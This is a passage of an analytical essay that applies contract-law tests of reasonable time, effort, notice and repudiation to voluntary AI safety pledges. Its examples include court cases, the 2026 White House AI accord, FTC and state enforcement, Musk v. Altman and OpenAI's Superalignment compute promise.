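*Hick* concerned a cargo of grain shipped to London, according to isurv's *Hick v Raymond & Reid*. The shipping documents gave no date for unloading it, and a dock strike stopped the work. The shipowner sued the firm that was due to receive the grain. He argued that the firm should have only the time unloading would ordinarily have taken, and should pay for any delay beyond that.

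Lord Herschell replied that nobody could say for certain what ordinary circumstances were. Unloading might be easier in summer than in winter, and bad weather could slow it for so long that the weather became extraordinary. He thought the only sound principle was to judge the time by "the circumstances which actually exist". The firm had no control over the strike, so it was not in breach. Lord Watson agreed that even a "protracted delay" was no breach if its causes were beyond the promisor's control and the promisor had not acted negligently or unreasonably.

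Herschell made one important exception. Circumstances do not extend the time if the promisor caused or contributed to the delay.

Later English judges added that they assess the time with hindsight. The court in *Astea (UK) Ltd v Time Group Ltd*, a 2003 software case, considered what would have been reasonable given everything that had happened by the time one party complained. It listed useful evidence, including any estimate the promisor gave, whether the work overran it and why, and whether the promisee had to take part in the work. So the parties' original expectations matter only as evidence of what was reasonable.

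The causes of a delay can be hard to sort out, as an old New Mexico dispute about a well shows. According to NMOneSource, a driller named Cowles worked at intervals for about 15 months on an artesian well, when similar wells nearby took three or four months. He lost his tools, which caused part of the delay. A judge applying *Hick* would have to decide whether he lost them through bad luck or poor drilling, and why he had worked only at intervals.

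By analogy, an AI company could claim extra time if a new export rule cut off its supply of chips, but not if it moved its safety researchers to a product launch. The case is harder if the company works steadily on a technical problem that proves much more difficult than anyone expected. On a generous reading of Watson, the company might never be late, and the time test would become little more than an efforts test. A court could reasonably answer that a company took that risk when it promised a finished result rather than an attempt.

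English courts have sometimes combined the best-efforts and reasonable-time tests. In *Monkland v. Jack Barclay* (1951), which Howard discusses, a car dealer promised its best endeavours to deliver a new car at the estimated time, but nobody filled in the date. The court read this as a promise of best endeavours to deliver within a reasonable time. The manufacturer then refused to supply cars to the dealer unless customers promised not to resell them, which the buyer refused to do. The court held that the dealer had tried, and that a reasonable time had not run out when the buyer sued.

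*Ford v. Cotesworth* held that when both sides must cooperate to complete the work, each must be reasonably diligent, instead of being bound to finish within a reasonable time. An AI company that promised to agree on a common safety standard with its competitors could similarly argue that it owes only reasonable diligence, because it cannot reach the agreement alone.

### Asking for performance

A promisor may honestly think that nobody is in a hurry. The official comments to the Uniform Commercial Code, as published by the D.C. Council, protect such a promisor by favouring notice and negotiation. Under them, good faith requires a party to give reasonable notification before treating a contract as breached because a reasonable time has run out. An unreasonably early demand counts only as a request, so a buyer cannot put a seller in breach by asking for the goods the day after signing.

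Some contracts give the promisee an even larger role. Howard describes *Jones v. Gibbons* (1853), in which the seller had to deliver goods "as required" by the buyer, who did not ask for them. The buyer had to ask within a reasonable time, but the seller could not declare the contract over just because that time had passed. He first had to notify the buyer to ask by a particular date. Howard thinks this notice period should be short, since a reasonable time has already passed.

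In other cases, notice mainly helps to prove that the promisor is already late. Alexi's *The court's decision on the issue of time* quotes an English judge, Lord Simon, who said that once a reasonable time had passed, the promisee could give notice setting a reasonable date for performance. The notice was evidence that the promisee thought a reasonable time had already passed.

The Court of Appeal for Ontario considered whether notice is always necessary in *2533619 Ontario Inc. (Calibrex Development Group) v. Lucadamo* (2024), a case about a land sale. John Lucadamo agreed in April 2017 to sell his lot for a housing development. The buyer, which later assigned the contract to Calibrex, had to apply for severance approval, meaning permission to divide the land. The sale would close 30 days after the approval, and an amendment set a target of 12 April 2018 that the parties could extend. Lucadamo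 asked about progress until August 2018, when he learned from the town that nobody had started the application.

He heard nothing more until surveyors and town officials arrived at his property unannounced in 2022. He refused to let them in and said the deal was over. Calibrex asked a court to enforce the sale, arguing that he should have given it a reasonable closing date before calling off the sale.

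The court disagreed. Calibrex had done nothing for almost five years and offered no explanation. Notice was only one factor, alongside the parties' relationship and expectations, the length of the delay and the reasons for it. The judge in *Stamm v. Ratz*, an earlier Ontario case about home renovations, had required notice, but he had no target date to guide him. Calibrex's target date was not binding, but it helped to show how much delay was reasonable.

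This approach is sensible because, under a strict rule about notice, a promisor that never reported its progress could carry on until somebody found out. It also suggests that a company gives a court a useful starting point when it says it "aims to" finish something by June, even if June is not a binding deadline. It is less clear who could send a valid notice when the pledge is to the public at large.

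Being late is not always serious enough to let the other party end the contract. Mondaq's *Time at large and termination of contracts for delay* describes an English engineering case in which a firm had two ways to end its contract with a late subcontractor. It could set a final deadline and make clear that meeting it was critical, or it could show that the delay had deprived it of substantially the whole benefit of the contract. SCL's *Do Your Contracts Need Rebooting?* reports a similar ruling about a software supplier. A promisor can therefore be in breach and still be bound by the contract to finish the work.

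### How long courts have allowed

A reasonable time is usually a question of fact, as Justia's *CACI No. 319. Interpretation* notes for California, so one case rarely settles another. Howard cites two Canadian examples in which the seller was on time. In one, a dealer had to order a car in a particular colour, and in the other, a piano differed from the maker's usual orders.

| Promise | Time taken | Result |
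|---|---|---|
| Deliver a car in a particular colour | 10 days | Reasonable |
| Pay for land (*McElwee*) | 30 days | Reasonable |
| Make and deliver an unusual piano | 4 months | Reasonable |
| Remove mine waste (*Excelsior*) | 5 months | Too long |
| Apply to divide land (*Calibrex*) | Almost 5 years | Too long |
| Sell 26 properties (*Burnside*) | More than 5 years | Still undecided in July 2018 |

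The piano took almost as long as Willson's gravel, but the maker had to build it, while the gravel was already in a pile. Howard would also shorten the time for fresh food and fashionable clothes, which lose their value if they arrive late. A safety test for an AI model also loses much of its value if the company finishes it after replacing the model.

### Promises that never finish

A promise such as "we will fund research" has no completion date because no grant, however large, completes it. Howard separates the time when a party must start from how long it must continue. A company that made this promise would have to start funding within a reasonable time, which is unlikely to be long if it only has to choose a recipient and pay, and then continue until the contract ended. If it never made a grant, it would have missed the time for starting. If it made grants for three years and then stopped,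 a court would have to decide whether it was entitled to stop.

A party can usually end a contract that has no fixed duration if it gives reasonable notice, as the UNIDROIT Principles require. The Uniform Commercial Code has a similar rule for contracts that call for repeated performances over an indefinite period, but it excuses notice if the contract ends because of an event the parties agreed on. English law reached a similar position for commercial contracts in *Martin-Baker v. Canadian Flight* (1955). Justice McNair gave the example of a contract to sell 100 tons of coal a month at a fixed price, which either side could end on reasonable notice. In an 1875 case about railway lines, the court had presumed that agreements with no fixed duration were permanent, but McNair thought any presumption in business contracts should favor a right to end them.

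Howard suggests two limits on this right, although he admits no court had decided either point. If a manufacturer has already made a year's supply of goods, the notice should be long enough for the buyer to take them and pay. If the contract shows that both sides expected a long relationship, neither should be able to end it shortly after signing. By analogy, a university that had hired researchers because of a funding promise would have a good argument for more than a month's notice.

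Giving notice can end a continuing promise, but not a promise to do something once. A company that has promised to publish a safety report still owes the report after giving six months' notice, and telling the promisee that it will never publish would be a repudiation. A company that no longer wants to keep a one-time promise may therefore prefer to describe it as a continuing one.

Some continuing promises cannot be ended by notice. Howard gives an Australian case, *Prints for Pleasure v. Oswald-Sealy* (1968), in which an agency was to continue as long as orders stayed at 10,000 prints a year or more. The parties had chosen how the agency would end, so the court refused to add another way to end it. In 1942 the High Court of Australia treated a price-maintenance agreement as perpetual because it would have been commercially useless if either side could withdraw.

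The American contracts scholar Samuel Williston thought courts would seldom read a promise as perpetual unless it was a promise not to do something, such as not to sue or not to carry on a business. This distinction could matter for AI pledges, because a promise never to build a certain kind of weapon looks more like a permanent commitment than a promise to fund research does, even though neither has an end date.

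### Repudiation before the time is up

If the promisor repudiates, the promisee can usually treat the contract as broken without waiting for a reasonable time to pass. In *Carswell v Collard*, another House of Lords case from 1893, Lord Herschell said the test for repudiation was how the conduct would affect a reasonable person. Under that test, a company could repudiate a promise without announcing anything, perhaps by dismissing everyone who could do the work and selling their equipment, though an executive's private doubts would not be enough.

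Long inactivity can have the same effect. The Ontario court treated Calibrex's neglect as a repudiation, which Lucadamo accepted by turning away the surveyors and refusing to deal with the company.

If the promisor's silence is ambiguous, section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets a buyer or seller of goods with reasonable grounds for doubt demand adequate assurance that the other party will perform. If they get none within a reasonable time, which cannot exceed 30 days, they can treat the contract as repudiated.

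The official comment that the D.C. Council publishes uses a 1920 case to illustrate both reasonable grounds for doubt and adequate assurance. A buyer of oils who usually paid within 10 days to get a discount suddenly stopped doing so, and the seller heard false rumours about his finances. The seller demanded cash or security, and the buyer sent a good credit report from his bank. For an undated promise, such a demand can limit a wait of unknown length to at most 30 days, but a promisor that can offer convincing evidence of progress keeps its remaining time.

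### When the time to sue begins

The law also limits how long a promisee can wait before suing. In *Caner v. Owners Realty Co* (1917), the California Court of Appeal said that the limitation period ordinarily starts when a reasonable time has ended if the contract sets no time for performance. It also found the claim for damages defective because the plaintiff had not alleged a demand for performance.

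An uncertain deadline is therefore risky for the promisee in both directions. If it sues too early, the promisor can say that performance is not yet due. If it waits until the delay is beyond dispute, the promisor can say that the deadline passed years ago and the claim is now too late. Burnside's argument that a reasonable time had ended, however long it was, would not fully answer this. He might also have to show that it had not ended too long ago. (OpenAI has raised a limitation defence in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit about its founding promises.)

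A promisee who delays suing is usually better off when the promise is continuing. If a company owes funding every year, each missed year is normally a new breach with its own limitation period, so a claim for the latest year can survive after the claim for the first year has expired.

### A worked timeline

Suppose that on 1 January 2024 an AI company contracts with a university to release a set of tests for dangerous behaviour in its models. The contract gives no date, but emails from that week show that both sides expected the work to take about 12 months. A fire that was not the company's fault then stops work for four months. Later, the company moves the team to a product launch for six months. On 1 July 2025 the university writes to ask for the tests by the end of September. The company releases them on 1 November 2025, 22 months after signing.

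If the law gives the university four years to sue, the dates are as follows.

| How the court fixes the time | Calculation | Earliest arguable breach | Time to sue ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectations at signing | 12 months | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2029 |
| Actual circumstances, without the company's own delay | 12 + 4 = 16 months | 1 May 2025 | 1 May 2029 |
| A deadline set by notice | End of September 2025 | 1 October 2025 | 1 October 2029 |

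The company would also like to count the six months for the product launch, which would give it 12 + 4 + 6 = 22 months and make the release exactly on time. Herschell's exception prevents this because the company chose to move the team.

An Ontario judge following *Calibrex* would not need the letter to find a breach. The 12-month estimate and the fire would support a deadline of about 1 May 2025, and the letter would be further evidence that the university had not agreed to the delay. A court that required notice might find no breach if the university had never written.

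If the company had instead announced on 1 September 2024 that it was abandoning the tests for good, the university could have claimed a breach that day, four months before the earliest date in the table. Without such an announcement, a claim filed by the university in June 2029 would be in time only if the court counted the limitation period from the deadline in the letter.

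## Whether contract tests can be applied to voluntary AI safety pledges

The university in the worked timeline could take its complaint about late tests to a judge because it had a contract. With most AI safety pledges, nobody has such a contract. A company publishes a statement, or an executive signs one at the White House, and no one gives anything in return. A sceptic could conclude that contract law has nothing to contribute, while others might argue that some pledges have legal force by another route, or that the tests are worth using even if nobody can sue.

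### Promises with no bargain behind them

The White House accord of September 2026 is very unlike a contract, although it was signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

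The one-page accord asks each company for four layers of control: monitoring its models for dangerous abilities and stopping them from hacking other systems, having an internal team check that the controls work, bringing in an independent outside auditor, and putting an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The four commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), also have no deadlines.

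Nobody paid the companies for these promises. The companies might have supplied consideration to one another, because one party's promise can normally support another's, and the accord's subtitle includes the words "Joint Commitment". But under the Restatement, parties can prevent a contract by making clear that they want no legal consequences. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, describing the accord as "commitments that are voluntary". That voluntariness alone would probably be enough for a judge to find no contract.

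The government doesn't seem to have promised the companies lighter regulation in exchange for signing, though one could argue that they signed to get it. The accord even suggests that it may make sense to turn its four steps into law.

A promisee is also hard to identify. The accord mentions building trust "with customers and the public", which makes the public a beneficiary at most. American law lets intended beneficiaries sue on a contract, but only if a contract exists.

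### Rights to revise and lofty language

A promise is illusory if its wording leaves the promisor free to do as it likes. Someone who says "I will buy your wheat if I feel like it" has promised nothing. Lady Duff-Gordon made roughly this argument about Otis Wood. AI companies often reserve the right to revise their safety policies. If a company can delete a pledge the day before it would have broken it, a sceptic can fairly ask whether the pledge committed the company to anything.

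Judges are also reluctant to hold companies to lofty language. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled on a suit that Hewlett-Packard's shareholders brought after the chief executive resigned over breaches of the ethics code he had promoted. The court held that such a code is "inherently aspirational". It sets out how staff should behave but does not guarantee that they will. The suit was about misleading investors, not breach of contract, but a company accused of breaking a pledge to "prioritise safety" would surely cite the ruling.

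Neither argument covers every pledge. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company promised its managers job security for as long as its business plans did not materially change, then later withdrew the promise without showing any such change. The Supreme Court of California allowed this, but only because the policy had lasted a reasonable time, the company gave reasonable notice, and it did not take away benefits that managers had already earned. The court rejected the argument that the company's power to end the policy made it illusory from the start.

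Pacific Bell's managers had given years of work in return for the company's promise, so the case does not show that a public pledge is a contract. It does suggest that a pledge the company may revise can still be used to judge its conduct, because the old wording applies until the company announces a change. The Hewlett-Packard decision protects statements of values much better than it protects a promise to publish a named report.

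The lack of a bargain makes the tests hard to apply, which is a more serious problem than unenforceability. Judges used the details of each deal to work out how much effort or time the promisor owed. Falstaff's royalty showed what the seller stood to lose, Auris had negotiated for the word "priority", and Willson had told the mine that he could start within two weeks. A pledge to the world at large has no price, negotiating history or emails between the parties, so anyone applying the tests has to guess at facts that a court would normally have in evidence.

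Some of the evidence used in contract cases is also available for voluntary AI safety pledges. Companies announce pledges in blog posts and interviews, where executives often estimate how long the work will take. In *Astea*, the English court counted a promisor's own estimate as evidence of a reasonable time. A company's handling of a pledge can also be compared with its other projects and with what its fellow signatories have done. This evidence is probably enough to judge a pledge that names a product, an amount or an action, but it is not enough to judge a promise to "prioritise" something.

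### Who could have relied on a pledge

Promissory estoppel can make a promise binding without a bargain. Under section 90 of the Restatement, this happens if the promisor should reasonably have expected the promise to lead someone to act, it did lead them to act, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. That person need not be the promisee, which helps in applying the doctrine to public statements. California courts also require a clear and unambiguous promise, so vague wording remains a problem.

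Suppose an AI company announces that it will give a new safety team a large budget and fund outside research. Four people might feel let down if it does neither.

| Person | What they did because of the pledge | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who joined the team | Left a better-paid job | The job offer may have promised less than the announcement |
| University laboratory | Hired staff to do the research | Relying on the pledge may have been unreasonable unless it named the laboratory |
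| Customer | Chose this company's chatbot over a rival's | Proving that the pledge made the difference |
| Worried member of the public | Nothing in particular | No reliance at all |

The researcher has the best claim. Recruits to AI companies do sometimes seem to act on such promises. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attracted scientists by promising that the company would remain a pure nonprofit, and that researchers took significant pay cuts to work there. But Florida is suing on behalf of its consumers, not those researchers.

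Estoppel may also provide much less than the promise was worth, because section 90 lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires". If the researcher gave up $400,000 a year for $250,000 and the company closed the team after 18 months, the loss from relying on the pledge was

($400,000 − $250,000) × 1.5 = $225,000

A court might award that sum but probably would not order the company to reopen the team, so even a successful claim would leave the public without the safety work.

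### Deception law and the FTC

Four days after the 2023 commitments, the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could enforce them. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, wherever the company made it. It has brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes, including two schemes for transferring European personal data to the United States. State attorneys general have almost the same powers.

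FTC enforcement avoids the problem of consideration because the FTC does not need a contract. It also makes evasive drafting less useful. Kelley Drye conceded that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies leeway, but the FTC looks at the overall impression on an ordinary consumer, "not … a contracts lawyer". The firm thought at least two commitments were specific enough to enforce immediately. These were the promises to test systems internally and externally for listed risks, and to report publicly what those systems could and could not do.

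The precedents fit an undated pledge less well. An investigator can check whether a company currently follows a data-transfer scheme as it claims, but a company that says it will develop a watermark may mean it sincerely and then do the work badly or slowly. The FTC would have to argue that the pledge gave a false impression, perhaps that serious work was under way. The two contract tests could help, since three years of inactivity would be decent evidence that no serious work was being done.

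The FTC must also show that the statement was likely to affect consumers' decisions. Such an effect is easy to believe for a claim that a chatbot is safe for children, but harder to believe for a promise about internal research. Courts also haven't tested the theory much, because most of the FTC's privacy cases settle, as the law firm admitted.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, that it is investigating AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). On 14 October it sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). On 26 October the agency demanded testimony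 from Anthropic executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). People at other AI companies received similar demands.

These reports describe an inquiry into consumer harm and do not mention the voluntary pledges. But the safeguarding and marketing documents the agency requested would let it compare what the companies told the public with what they did.

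Even a successful FTC case may not bring a fine. For a first deceptive statement, the agency usually gets an order, and it can seek civil penalties if the company later breaks that order. For an undated pledge, an order might be more useful than a fine, because it could include the deadlines and measures the company left out.

### State lawsuits and a state statute

State attorneys general have moved faster than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 for each violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). In a further suit, eight states also rely on consumer protection law and allege that OpenAI misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was (Katz, *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*, October 2026).

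The Florida complaint describes OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power to a safety team and alleges that the team received far less. But this appears in the background section on Altman's management. The unfair practices listed in the first count include missing warnings, weak age checks, inadequate safety testing, and false claims of safety and reliability. Florida seems to be using the pledge mainly as evidence of the company's attitude.

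California has given some safety promises legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

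A developer can still revise its framework, but it has to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This requirement partly answers the worry about illusory promises. The developer also writes much of the framework, so it can protect itself by promising little or using vague words. If a framework promises "reasonable efforts" or sets no date, someone will have to decide what compliance means, and a judge could well borrow from the contract cases.

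Stock market listings may create another way to hold companies to their safety pledges, because once a company sells shares to the public, securities law covers what it tells investors about safety. Anthropic was presenting its planned share sale to investors on the day the FTC demanded its executives' testimony. However, the Hewlett-Packard case suggests that general statements of values will rarely support a claim.

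### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk had a much better claim to be a promisee than any member of the public. He helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had broken a promise to keep it a nonprofit. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he asked the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove both men from their posts and undo the company's restructuring.

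None of Musk's claims against OpenAI that went to trial was for breach of contract. He alleged breach of charitable trust (misusing property given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). He also accused Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, of aiding the breach of trust. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the court would have had to decide whether the founders' messages to Musk had created a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations came with no commitment to stay a nonprofit.

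The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, as Musk alleged. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, the nine jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, they found that Musk had sued too late.

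The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 for breach of charitable trust, August 2022 for unjust enrichment and November 2021 for a third claim. Musk said the breach was not complete, or he did not know of it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed its limit on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit company in 2019. The jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

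Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to dismiss the case before trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts behind these dates. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but she adopted it at once and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

OpenAI's lead lawyer called the result "substantive", while Musk's lawyer called the defence technical. Musk's lawyer was right that the jury made no finding on the alleged breach. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw no problem with OpenAI's for-profit company, but the jurors did not have to decide whether they agreed.

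Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Goldman reports that the judge expected him to struggle on appeal because whether he had sued in time was a question of fact. There seems to be no report that he has filed an appeal in *Musk v. Altman*. An appeal involving his company xAI followed that summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.

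The case shows how easily a promisee can wait too long to sue over a company's promise to stay as it is. OpenAI changed in stages, in 2019, 2023 and 2025, and after each change a promisee could still hope that it might keep its promise.

### Judging a pledge without a court

Whether or not the law helps them, researchers judge AI pledges when deciding where to work, journalists when reporting that a promise has lapsed, and legislators when deciding whether voluntary measures are enough. Without an agreed test, a critic can call a pledge broken as soon as the results disappoint, and a company can say indefinitely that the work is continuing. Under the contract tests, the critic has to say whether the company promised a result or an effort, what a fair comparison would be, and roughly when the time ran out, and the company has to answer on the same points.

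The signers of the 2026 accord have little ground to object to having contract tests applied to their pledges. They wrote that the controls were critical "regardless of whether this is required of companies", and that each company was "committed to doing this". They also expected that legislators might one day turn the accord into law. Legislators considering that step will want to know whether the companies carried out the voluntary version.

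The public lacks the evidence that parties to a lawsuit can usually get through discovery, which gives each side a right to the other's documents. The *Musk* trial brought out hundreds of pages of emails, text messages and meeting notes, along with Brockman's diary, in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out.

Others could then use this material. Florida's complaint, filed two weeks after the verdict, quotes both the diary and a former board member's testimony. But it relies on a magazine article based on interviews for its account of how much computing power the safety team received. Nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its usage records or question the article's sources under oath.

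An FTC investigation can compel documents without a trial, but the agency normally keeps them confidential unless it brings a case.

Outsiders who lack evidence can also judge a company too harshly. Without the trial evidence, J&J's understaffing of Monarch's urology team would probably have looked like a broken promise. An AI company may likewise have a good reason for a stalled project but be unwilling to publish that reason if it involves security or trade secrets.

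The public can judge some pledges more reliably than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report or named an auditor, but how hard a research team tried is mostly hidden, so an outsider's conclusion about effort should usually be provisional. Judge Friendly's rule that an apparently indifferent promisor must explain itself seems fair here too. Unlike Friendly, though, a critic cannot treat a failure to explain as decisive, only as one piece of evidence.

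The public also has no remedy. Brieant could award damages for Falstaff's neglect, and Lucadamo could keep his land. People who conclude that an AI company has broken its word can stop buying its products, decline to work there or press for legislation, but only legislation, if passed, could compel the company to keep its pledge.

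## Four AI safety pledges judged by the contract tests

Suppose a judge could enforce an AI company's public promises the way Brieant enforced Falstaff's. Four pledges have enough of a public record to be judged this way. In 2023 OpenAI promised computing power for safety research, and a group of companies promised the White House that they would prioritise research on societal risks. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic had also promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026.

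The verdicts below apply the contract tests by analogy and are not legal conclusions. They rest on public evidence, so some could easily change if internal budgets and emails came out.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI aimed to solve the problem within the four years, but admitted that it was "not guaranteed to succeed".

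The goal is a promise of effort at most. OpenAI could work hard for four years, fail to solve the problem and still have kept its word. The compute pledge looks more like a promise of a result. OpenAI had already secured the compute, so there was little risk of failure, and the company is more like the seller who promised 20 tons of steel than the space agency launching a satellite.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Its compute came out of the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. The team could ask for extra chips between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the 25 or so people still on the team. Leike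 wrote that they had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Five of them said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman. Another said it had troubled the team from the start.

One source also said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could mean "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years", or perhaps 1% or 2% a year until a much larger final year. Let C be the amount of computing that OpenAI's July 2023 supply could do in one year. If OpenAI owed 20% each year, the total was

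4 × 0.20C = 0.80C

If it owed 5% a year, the total was

4 × 0.05C = 0.20C

The larger figure fits how chips work, because a company that sets aside a fifth of its chips this year still has them next year. The phrase "over the next four years" fits the smaller figure slightly better. Judges often resolve such doubt against the party that chose the words, which would favour the larger figure.

This choice determines how damaging Kahn's evidence is. Ten months into a schedule of 5% a year, OpenAI would have owed about 4%. If the team had received 4%, its members could honestly say they never got close to 20%, even though OpenAI was on schedule. If the team was supposed to have 20% of the 2023 supply from the first day, the same testimony describes a clear shortfall.

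Either amount shrinks as a share of OpenAI's total compute, because the promise covers only compute secured by July 2023. The table shows how much of each year's supply the promise would take up if, for illustration, the total doubled every year. It includes a version in which OpenAI gives 1%, 1%, 2% and then 16%.

| Year ending | Total supply | 20% each year | 5% a year | Mostly in the last year |
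|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | C | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| July 2025 | 2C | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | 4C | 5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| July 2027 | 8C | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2% |
| All four years | 15C | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Anyone who understood the pledge as a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI had would expect far more than this. Some US senators seem to have understood it that way, because in 2024 they asked the company whether it would honour its commitment of "20 percent of its computing resources". On the doubling assumption, even the most generous version would take only 2.5% of the supply in the final year. Delay also makes the promise easier to keep, since the 16% that OpenAI left until last would take only 2% of that year's supply.

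OpenAI's best defence is its statement to the senators that it had committed at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years. It said it had always intended this for safety work across the company, not for one team, and was still upholding the commitment.

The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI offered the compute for solving a problem, not to a named team, and wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But it described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. The purpose OpenAI named in 2023 was therefore narrower than "AI safety", and compute spent on stopping a chatbot from giving harmful answers shouldn't count towards the fifth.

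The four years end on 5 July 2027, so until then a promisee would have to show repudiation or a lack of effort.

There is some evidence of repudiation. OpenAI broke up the team it had called its "chief basic research bet". By Kahn's account, the approach to safety that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then described put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones. But OpenAI told the senators that it still meant to perform, and other teams could use the same chips. The senators' question resembled a demand for adequate assurance. The oil buyer whose credit was in doubt answered such a demand with a bank's report, whereas OpenAI restated its commitment without saying how much compute it had allocated so far. A judge might find that answer weak but probably wouldn't treat it as a refusal to perform.

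OpenAI's position on effort is weaker. If it promised four years of serious work, refusing the team's requests while its share was far below 20% is the kind of conduct Falstaff had to explain. A shortage of chips would be a poor explanation, since OpenAI had promised chips it had already secured. OpenAI would do better to show that other teams were using the compute for the same research. Kahn's sources, who knew what their own team received, might not have known about this other work. OpenAI would also have trouble justifying a plan to leave most of the compute until the last year, because researchers trying to solve a problem within four years would have little time left to use it.

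The most likely verdict is that OpenAI has not yet broken its promise of compute, which isn't due yet, but that its effort in the first ten months fell short. The finding about effort has perhaps a two-in-three chance of being right, given that OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions and gave the senators no usage figures.

### Priority for research on societal risks

The companies that made the 2023 watermarking pledge also promised the White House that they would "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", including work on bias, discrimination and privacy. They committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams (the staff who handle abuse of a company's products), advancing safety research and privacy, protecting children, and managing the risks of AI.

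The commitments set no date, but they were meant to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. California's 2025 law on frontier AI deals with catastrophic risks, so it probably hasn't ended a promise about bias and privacy.

Like a promise to fund research, this is a continuing promise, so a company had to start soon after signing and then keep going.

The word "prioritize" suggests a comparison, as "priority" did in J&J's contract. For an AI company, the natural comparison is with its other research, such as work on making its models more capable. Suppose a company had 20 of its 1,000 researchers working on societal risks when it signed, and 40 of 4,000 two years later. The number working on these risks has doubled, but their share of all researchers has fallen from 2% to 1%. The company could fairly claim that it had advanced this research, but it would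 struggle to show that it had prioritized it.

No public source has that kind of figure for all the signatories. The fullest check on the commitments is a 2025 conference paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, which made 480 decisions. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

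Two of the researchers scored all 480 cases separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The whole group then discussed the rest. They used only what companies had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3%, but it signed only in July 2024, a year after the first companies. The average score was a little over half. The pledge on societal risks had four indicators: empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Only Google and Inflection, a chatbot company, earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams.

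These scores are good evidence of what companies disclosed but weak evidence of how hard they tried. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything about their work, so a company that didn't earn a point may have done the work without announcing it.

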